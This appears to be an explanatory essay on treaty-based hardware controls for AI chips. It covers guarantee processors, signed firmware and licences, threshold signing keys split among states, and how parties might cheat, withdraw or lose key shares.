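*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting the security processor, which it calls the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor could read the data and instructions passing in and out of the chip and block any work that broke its rules. One rule might cap the computation in a training run, and another might require automatic safety tests at intervals during training. The rules would be part of the processor's firmware, so a single signed update could change what every chip in the scheme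 is allowed to do.

States could also sign operating licences, each of which lets a chip run until a set date. To turn the chip off, the signers only have to let its licence expire. This works better than sending a stop command, because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command, but could not forge the next licence.

| What the group signs | What the message contains | What happens if the group does not sign |
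|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | New code for the guarantee processor | The old code, with any flaws, stays in use until it expires |
| Change of rules | New limits on what the chips may run | The old limits stay in force until they expire |
| Operating licence | An expiry date and the oldest firmware version allowed | The chip stops, or falls back to a few basic functions |
| Approval of one training run | A description of the run | The run cannot start |

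The basic functions in the third row would protect owners from a total shutdown. For example, a chip might always be able to work in a small cluster, or to run an AI model the authorities had approved as safe. But nobody could force owners to update these functions, so a flaw in them could be permanent.

### The check inside the chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a short program for checking updates. The chip stores a list of authorized signers and their public keys. When an update arrives, the chip computes a hash, a short digest that changes if anyone alters the file. It then checks each attached signature against the signer's public key, skipping unknown and repeated signers, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. A separate safeguard compares the update's version number with one in secure memory, so that the owner cannot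 reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

With a shared key, the chip would check only one signature, and states could join or leave by resharing the key, without any change to the chips. With separate keys, each chip would need an update to add a new member's key to its list, so a chip that has spent two years in a warehouse would still have the old list. A shared key also saves space, but this hardly matters because a few extra signatures add little to a firmware file.

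Separate keys are better for expelling a state, because a chip that has removed the state's key from its list no longer accepts its signature. With a shared key, old shares still work after a resharing if enough of them survive. Separate signatures also show which states approved an update, and the chip can require different numbers of them for different changes, such as four for new code but three for a small change to a setting. A group that shares a key would need a second key, with its own shares and public key, to have a second threshold.

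The two methods can be combined. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as a bloc with a single vote. The bloc could hold a shared key while the major powers kept their own keys, and chips would not need to track the bloc's membership.

*Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a carmaker's root key authorizes intermediate keys that sign the firmware. A thief who obtained the signing keys could send malicious but validly signed firmware to the whole fleet. States could likewise use their shared key only to authorize a working key, as ICANN does, but whoever held the working key could then sign code alone.

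Neither method helps if an attacker can skip the signature check. Someone with physical access can install altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage during the check, which can make the check pass if the chip isn't protected against this attack. Long-lived chips would also need signatures that quantum computers cannot forge, which rules out BLS.

### Who would sign under the published proposals

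In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign each update. The manufacturer installs the approvers' public keys when it assembles the device. Each update expires after a period such as three months, so owners must install the next one. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

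The unanimity rule prevents a majority from writing rules against one state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that only that state uses. It also means that the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. The alternative is to require only k of n votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block an update by themselves. They put that number at n − k, but that would leave k votes, enough to pass the update, so a state would need n − k + 1.

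The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants states to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members. Article VII lists remote deactivation among the permitted ways of checking how chips are used, which would let the Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The article does not explain how the two states would divide that power.

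Dividing a signing key between only two states is difficult. If chips needed a licence from both, either state could shut down every chip in the world by refusing to sign. If a licence from either were enough, each could keep its own chips running no matter how it used them. A third member would allow a compromise in which any two of the three could issue a licence.

Scher and colleagues do not rely on such mechanisms at first, partly because owners could decline to update their chips' firmware. They would instead gather all clusters with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared sites, where inspectors could watch them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

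*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also treats security features on the chip as only one of six layers of verification. The others include whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence, and devices that monitor network traffic or power use. The paper recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action, because a tool for checking compliance could become a tool for coercion. A treaty with other working layers could survive the loss of its signing key, which might end a treaty that relied on licences alone.

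### The position in December 2026

No treaty body is known to hold a signing key for AI chips, and no chip on the market is known to require signatures from several states. The technology may also be years away. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins work on them. If work began in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding processors to existing hardware would be quicker but less secure. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand covert attacks by states, and wrote that they knew of no significant progress since.

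The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March. Within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips would need a mechanism for checking whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits of the buyer's site. In November, Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

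The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia could do this with firmware that it alone signed, so the bill would not create a shared key. But if chips had to report their location, foreign buyers would have a stronger reason to want a say in what the firmware does.

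The United States and China have not come close to discussing the subject. Their presidents discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the countries held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls their first AI dialogue. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The next high-level exchange was due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

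That month, the US government said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work. A joint signing key would require a much more detailed agreement, covering what each signature permits, who reviews the code, and what happens when someone refuses to sign.

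### Deciding whether to sign

Members of drand don't have to judge whether to sign, because the round numbers are fixed in advance. States signing firmware would receive a file from someone else and need to know what it does. The signature would cover that file, not the human-readable source code, so each state would have to read the source code, compile it, and confirm that the result matched the file exactly.

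Reviewing code is hard even when the people involved trust each other. drand's developers reviewed every line of version 2 and still missed its worst flaw. Reviewers working for a state would also have to look for flaws that a rival had deliberately hidden.

Some states would therefore refuse to sign, and sometimes they would be right to. A missing signature in the League almost certainly means a fault, but in a treaty body it could also mean an objection or an attempt to extract a concession. A state that wanted to block an update could hide this by claiming that its equipment had failed.

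Reviewing a security patch carries a further risk because the patch reveals the flaw it repairs. Every state that inspects the patch learns how to attack chips that do not yet have it, and a longer review leaves more time for such attacks. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state discovers a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. If that state also had a veto, it could keep the flaw secret and refuse to sign the repair, leaving it the only state not bound by the treaty.

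Because the approvers of a chip treaty would choose what to sign, they could also sign two contradictory things, which drand's members cannot do. For example, they might all sign a stricter update, and then a few of them might secretly extend the old version for use in their own data centers. Chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make secret extensions harder, but would let a smaller group block extensions for everyone's chips. Chips could report which version they are running, although a state could claim to have lost the chips it wanted to hide. Each approver could also keep its key in a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such devices to further research.

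A state can prove that it signed something by producing the signature, but proving that it did not would require evidence from every device that holds its key. A shared key makes this harder because the evidence must also cover every surviving old share. Even if a secret signature came to light, it would not identify its signers.

### Late signatures and dead shares

drand's quicknet signs 28,800 times a day. If a node stops contributing, the other members can notice within seconds. A group that issues a firmware update every three months signs four times a year, and it may use only as many shares as it needs each time. A state that is never among the first to respond could have a broken device or a forgotten password for years without anyone finding out.

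If each key share has a 5% chance of becoming unusable in a given year, and nobody tests or replaces any, about 77% will still work after five years. A group of 20 would lose four or five on average.

The members could easily prevent this if they were willing. Once a month, they could all sign a sentence that contains the date and that no chip would accept as firmware. They could check each partial signature separately, since a majority with working shares could produce a valid group signature even if another member's share no longer worked. A state that repeatedly missed the test would have to explain why before the group urgently needed its share.

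Delays in signing do more harm with AI chips than with a randomness beacon. When drand stalls, most users only have to wait. If states sign a security patch late, attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. If they sign licences late, the chips stop working, which disrupts any hospitals or companies that depend on them.

Licences can allow for some delay in renewal. If each lasts 90 days and the group issues new ones every 30 days, the chips still have 60 days left when a renewal is due, which gives the group time to repair equipment or settle a dispute. But a state caught cheating just after a renewal could keep its chips running for another 90 days. Licences of 14 days with weekly renewals would cut this to two weeks, but would leave the group only one week to fix a failure.

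Parties can't build up a similar reserve of urgent patches, because a patch can't be signed until it is written. The League's members could at least install Randamu's repair for version 2 without a vote. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification systems that can withstand highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to build. If AI systems find flaws in chip firmware quickly, states may need to approve patches far more often than every three months.

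### What a state could gain by cheating

A dishonest majority of the League might gain something from early access to random numbers and timelocked files, but cheating would ruin a service that the members run for their own benefit. If enough of the states holding shares of a chip key were dishonest, they could remove the limits on their own chips or disable a rival's chips.

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of the temptation. They give the existing balance of power a value of 1 to each side and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let v be the value of winning a race to develop AI, w the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, and p the chance that the race ends in one. If losing the race is worth nothing, cheating has an expected value of

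(1 − p) × w × v

With v = 1.5 and w = 0.75, this falls below 1 when p exceeds about 11%. Aarne and Petrie similarly conclude that a perceived risk of around 10% could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. But control of a shared key could raise w. If disabling the other side's chips gave the cheater a 90% chance of winning, p would have to exceed 26% before cheating stopped being worthwhile.

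The model assumes that the other side can respond by leaving the agreement too. But if its chips enforce the rules automatically, it may first have to get around the restrictions on its own chips. A unanimity rule would make this harder, because the cheating state could refuse to sign an update that released the others. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based only on checking compliance would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce.

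On the other hand, rules built into chips prevent a state from abandoning its commitments overnight, which matters if a short burst of forbidden training could do great damage. Many states might also accept the risks of a shared key if the alternative were leaving the manufacturer and its home government in sole control.

### Keeping shares offline

Signing rarely also allows security measures that drand cannot use. A drand node must keep its share on a running, connected server, which exposed it to the version 2 flaw. A state that signs four times a year could keep its share on an offline device in a safe and require several officials to be present to use it.

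BLS signatures suit this well because the signers do not have to be online at the same time. Each state could take two weeks to inspect an update, sign it offline, and deliver its short partial signature on paper. Key generation and resharing need several exchanges of messages, so the states could send delegations to one room for those steps and avoid the network faults that disrupted the League's ceremonies.

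Officials who hold a ceremony only a few times a year will have little practice, though, and even the League's experienced operators often failed to complete theirs. Monthly test signatures would give officials practice and reveal shares that no longer work, but each time the safe is opened, someone could steal or misuse the share.

Licensing each chip separately could remove the advantages of signing slowly. If a million chips each needed a new licence every three months, the group would have to sign about 11,000 a day, or one every eight seconds. Officials could not inspect each one, so the key shares would have to go back onto connected machines that signed automatically. The group could avoid this by holding one ceremony each quarter to sign a list of approved chips that people had already checked.

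## Choosing shares and thresholds for treaty parties

Suppose five states agree to hold the signing key for AI chips jointly. Each keeps three shares on separate offline devices, which makes 15 in all. They want no three states to be able to sign on their own, and they want the remaining four to be able to keep signing if one leaves.

Any three parties have nine shares between them, so the threshold t must be at least 10 to stop them from signing on their own. If one party leaves, 12 shares remain, so t can be at most 12 if the others are to keep signing. Thresholds of 10, 11 and 12 meet both requirements. If a second party leaves, the nine remaining shares are too few to sign at any of these thresholds. A threshold of 9 would fix that, but it would let any three parties sign on their own from the first day.

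### A rule for equal parties

The same reasoning works for any number of equal parties. Let m parties have c shares each. To resist b colluders, the threshold must be greater than bc. To survive w departures, it can be no greater than (m − w)c. A threshold that does both exists only if

bc < (m − w)c, which means b + w < m

Giving each party more shares does not ease the tradeoff between resisting colluders and surviving departures, because the number of shares per party cancels out. Five parties can resist three colluders and survive one departure, or resist two and survive two. To resist three and survive two, they would need a sixth party.

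Having several shares each does help with broken devices, and it affects which threshold is best:

| Threshold, out of 15 | Extra shares three colluding parties need to sign | Devices that can fail after one party leaves | Parties needed to dictate the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The last column applies Baird's attack on key generation, which takes n − t + 2 colluding nodes. At a threshold of 12, the attack takes five nodes, so two parties, with six between them, could carry it out. Publishing hashes of the commitments first would protect against the attack at all four thresholds. If that precaution fails, a threshold of 10 is the safest of the three workable ones, and it also leaves two spare devices after one party leaves.

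Key generation also needs care because drand assumes that malicious nodes make up less than half the group, whereas three colluding parties would have nine of the 15. Breidenbach and colleagues designed their protocol to tolerate any number of corrupt members below the threshold, but if the members also run the system that orders everyone's messages, fewer than a third of them can be corrupt. Delegations meeting in one room could instead compare the messages directly.

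Powerful states may want more shares than the others. Shamir had suggested giving important members several shares, as Simmons (1990) recounts in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*. But unequal shares make the two demands harder to reconcile. Suppose the five parties hold 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1 shares. The two largest together have 10, so the threshold must be at least 11 to stop them from signing without the others. If either of them leaves, the remaining parties have only 10 shares and cannot sign.

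### Two rival blocs

A flat threshold counts shares no matter who holds them. Simmons describes a different rule, for a treaty under which two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team must agree to an action, so it cannot go ahead without two Russians however many Americans agree.

If each team has three members, a flat threshold of 4 out of 6 would let three Americans act with a single Russian. A threshold of 5 would guarantee at least two from each team, but the group could not act if more than one member were missing. Under Simmons's two-level rule, it could act even with one member missing from each team.

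A shared BLS key can enforce such a rule without any change to the chip. The private key is the sum of two numbers, one for each bloc, and each bloc splits its number among its members. In the running example, the secret 5 could be split into 7 and 11, because 7 + 11 = 18, which is 5 modulo 13. For the message with H(m) = 16, one bloc produces 16^7 = 49 modulo 53 and the other produces 16^11 = 47 modulo 53. Their product modulo 53 is 24, the same signature as before.

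Each bloc can reshare its own number without asking the other, but it cannot replace the other's number. Either bloc can therefore stop all signing by refusing to take part, or stop it permanently by destroying enough of its own shares.

This follows from the b + w rule. With two blocs, m is 2. If neither may sign alone, b is 1, so w must be 0. Any arrangement that stops each of two rivals from signing alone therefore gives both a veto. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has this structure, because its Executive Council starts with two members and takes proactive decisions only by consensus.

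Adding neutral parties helps only if each rival accepts that it can be outvoted. Suppose the five equal parties are two pairs of allies and one neutral state. A threshold of 7, 8 or 9 would let signing continue if either pair left, but it would also let one pair and the neutral state sign new rules over the other pair's objections. A threshold of 10 would give either pair a veto. When states choose a threshold, they should therefore count parties that are likely to act together as one bloc.

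Two levels cause less trouble inside a party, because it already controls all its own devices. Each of the five parties could receive one share of a key with a threshold of 4 and split that share so that any two of its three devices can use it. A thief would then need eight devices, two from each of four parties, instead of ten. But if one party left, the other four could each lose a device and still sign, while in the flat design they could lose only two devices in total.

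### A party that stops upgrading

Suppose parties using the flat design choose a threshold of 10, sign a test message every month, renew 90-day licences every 30 days and reshare every quarter.

A party might stop maintaining its devices without saying it was leaving, as cLabs did on the League's testnet. The other four would have 12 shares. They could demand an explanation after the first missed test and leave the silent party out of the next quarterly resharing. With a new threshold of 7 to 9 out of 12, they could survive another departure, but they would resist two colluders instead of three. The silent party could receive new shares if it came back.

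They should reshare promptly, because the testnet McClurg described gradually came close to halting in this way. If a second treaty party went offline before the others had reshared, the remaining parties would have only nine shares and could neither sign nor reshare. The chips would run for another 60 to 90 days, until their licences expired. One working share from either absent party would be enough to resume signing. If all six missing shares were permanently lost, the chips would need a new public key.

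A separate licence key with a threshold of 7 to 9 would still let any three parties keep the chips running on the old rules, although they could not sign new firmware. Any three could also cut off the other two by refusing them licences.

Test signatures give the earliest warning if they require more members than a real signature does. *RFC 1*, a design document for the bitcoin service tBTC, sets the number of members who must answer a test above the number needed to sign, and the minimum for completing key generation higher still. The treaty parties might require 13 working devices for a test and 14 for key generation. A test would then fail if one party was missing, while the other four could still sign.

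The test message must also have no other use. Threshold Network's *Heartbeat* describes test messages that cannot also serve as Bitcoin transactions, which are at least 61 bytes long. However, a state could pass every test and still refuse to sign an update it disliked.

### A party that withdraws

Treaties usually require notice before a state leaves. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends four months, about how long the fastest construction of a frontier AI data center has taken. A four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

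The remaining parties should try to reshare before the notice period ends, because a second departure before they succeed would leave them unable to reshare. The treaty could require a first attempt within 30 days of the notice, which would leave about three months of a four-month notice period for further attempts. They may need that time, as the League did when it admitted Tierion.

The deadline for resharing should run from the state's notice of withdrawal, even if the other parties dispute its right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. If resharing had to wait until such a dispute was settled, the departing state's shares could remain current for years. If a state left without notice, missed tests would have to trigger the same deadline.

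The departing state would keep its three old shares, which resharing does not disable. To sign with them, it would need seven more old shares from the other parties. If any two of the remaining parties destroyed all their old shares, at most nine would be left, one fewer than signing requires. If somebody had already collected ten, the only remedy would be to put a new public key in the chips.

Witnesses from other states could watch the destruction, but they could not rule out that somebody had copied a share earlier. Witnessing would therefore be worth little unless the parties had checked the devices and controlled them from the beginning. Aarne and Petrie propose testing random samples of finished chip-security devices, and the parties could do the same with the devices that hold their shares. Suppose they build 30, draw 15 at random for use and take the rest apart. If a state has tampered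 with three of the 30, the parties have an 89% chance of taking apart at least one of those three.

The other four could also leave the departing state's chips off the next list of licences, which would stop them within 90 days. Scher and colleagues suggest chip locks that require several parties' approval for this purpose. A state that expects this may refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie think states would more readily give up a veto if their chips kept some basic functions after the rules expired.

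### A flaw in the common software

If all 15 devices ran the same program, a flaw like the one in version 2 of drand could expose the whole key. Because the devices are offline, the parties would have until the next signing session, up to a month away, to review and install a fix. If they needed longer, they could skip one licence renewal, since the chips' licences would still have 60 days left.

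Separately written programs would help more if each party ran a different one on each of its three devices. If each party instead used a single program, and only three were available, two parties would have to share one. A bug that crashed the shared program would stop six devices and leave nine, too few to sign. With a different program on each of a party's devices, a crash would stop five and leave exactly the 10 needed. If the flaw instead gave a dishonest party control of the affected devices, that party would have seven shares, its own three and one from each of the others, which is still too few to sign.

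The two-level design does even better here. One faulty program would affect only one device in each party, and each party could still use its share with the other two devices. This would hold even after one party had left, when the same crash would stop the flat design. Takeover flaws in two of the three programs would defeat either design. Once an attacker had the key, repairing the software would not take it back, and the chips would need a new key.

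Independent programs cost money. Filecoin (2026) announced $252,000 for Forest in August, partly to maintain a variety of client software. That is a lot for a volunteer network but very little for five governments. Paying for the programs would be easier for them than recruiting three teams that did not copy one another's code and making all three programs work in the same ceremony.

### Losing the maintaining body

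If the organization that wrote the software closed, as Randamu did, the devices would keep signing. The parties would need to find a replacement by the next quarterly resharing, or sooner if someone reported a flaw. Each party should therefore have the source code and the tools for compiling it, and at least two teams should already have produced a working release. The parties would need a new key only if device failures left fewer than 10 shares, or if the organization's staff had copies of 10. They could prevent the staff from getting those copies by never letting the organization run their devices.

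The League's recent experience shows why a treaty should settle funding in advance. In August, Filecoin classed randomness as one of its network's essential functions and committed $31,000 to drand for relays and quarterly resharing through December. It listed the recipient as "Drand by Randamu", although Randamu had closed six months earlier.

States could use assessed contributions, dues that a treaty requires its members to pay according to a formula. The dues should be high enough to cover the annual cost even if one member refuses to pay. If each of the five parties paid a quarter of the cost, any four could cover it, and in normal years the fifth payment would build up a reserve. This is the easiest safeguard for states to adopt because it needs no new technology. The maintainer would still run short of money if two members stopped paying at the same time for long enough to use up the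 reserve.

### A dormant key in every chip

If the parties lose a key or someone steals it, they need to get a new public key onto the chips without relying on the old one, which may be impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design that spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip. Each circuit checks licences against public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes during production, so only new chips could contain a new key. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Replacing a key would not require repeating all that development, but could still take years.

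The manufacturer could instead put two public keys in each chip from the start. The parties would sign with the first key and keep the shares of the second in separate safes. If they lost the first key or someone stole it, they could use the second to sign a command for the chips to switch to it.

For this to work, the chips must obey the dormant key without any signature from the active one, so the dormant key's threshold matters just as much as the active key's. If the parties set it at 9 so that the dormant key would still work after two of them left, any three parties could use it to take over the chips at any time. If they set it at 10, the dormant key would help after a theft or an accident, but not after two parties had left.

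A neutral custodian could hold three shares of the dormant key as a sixth party. With 18 shares and a threshold of 10 to 12, the key would resist collusion by any three of the six parties, including the custodian, and survive two departures. Simmons describes another option, in which the members' shares reveal nothing, even when combined, until someone releases one more piece of information. A custodian could keep that piece until an emergency, but the dormant key would be useless if the custodian lost it or refused to release it.

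Breidenbach and colleagues' protocol could deliver the shares to backup devices that never connect to a network. It would also suit the circuits in Ansari's example, which check ECDSA signatures. They say the bias in Pedersen's key generation, the kind drand uses, makes shared ECDSA keys insecure. Using a different signature scheme for the dormant key would also protect the parties if someone broke the first scheme. A dormant key is probably the most valuable of these safeguards against theft, but the parties have to decide on it before the factory makes the chips.

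### Can a key hold a treaty together?

A skeptic could accept the arithmetic and still object that no threshold makes a state cooperate, because a government can order its officials to leave the safe closed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the same problem with shared export controls on chips, describing them as hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Ross Anderson attributes much of the force of nuclear non-proliferation to a culture, backed by treaties and inspections, that states built over years of diplomacy and restraint.

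The objection is right about willingness, but a shared key can change what a state gains by defecting and how soon the others find out. In the five-party design, a state that defects alone cannot sign rules that favor itself, learn the key or stop the others from signing. If it stops taking part, the others notice at the next monthly test. Its licensed chips stop working within 90 days, unless it can break their protection. Without a shared key, a manufacturer's home government might be able to order a firmware change overnight.

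Some forms of defection would stay hidden. A state could keep copies of old shares, or four states could secretly sign an exemption for themselves. Two parties that leave together can also stop all signing, which a single defector cannot do.

A state can also leave the system by making chips without the controls. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be gradual, which would give other states time to react. They note that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that states could deliberately spread production so that no country acquires one. A state with a hidden stock of unrestricted chips would need a data center to put them in but not a chip factory, and the fastest builders have finished a data center in about four months.
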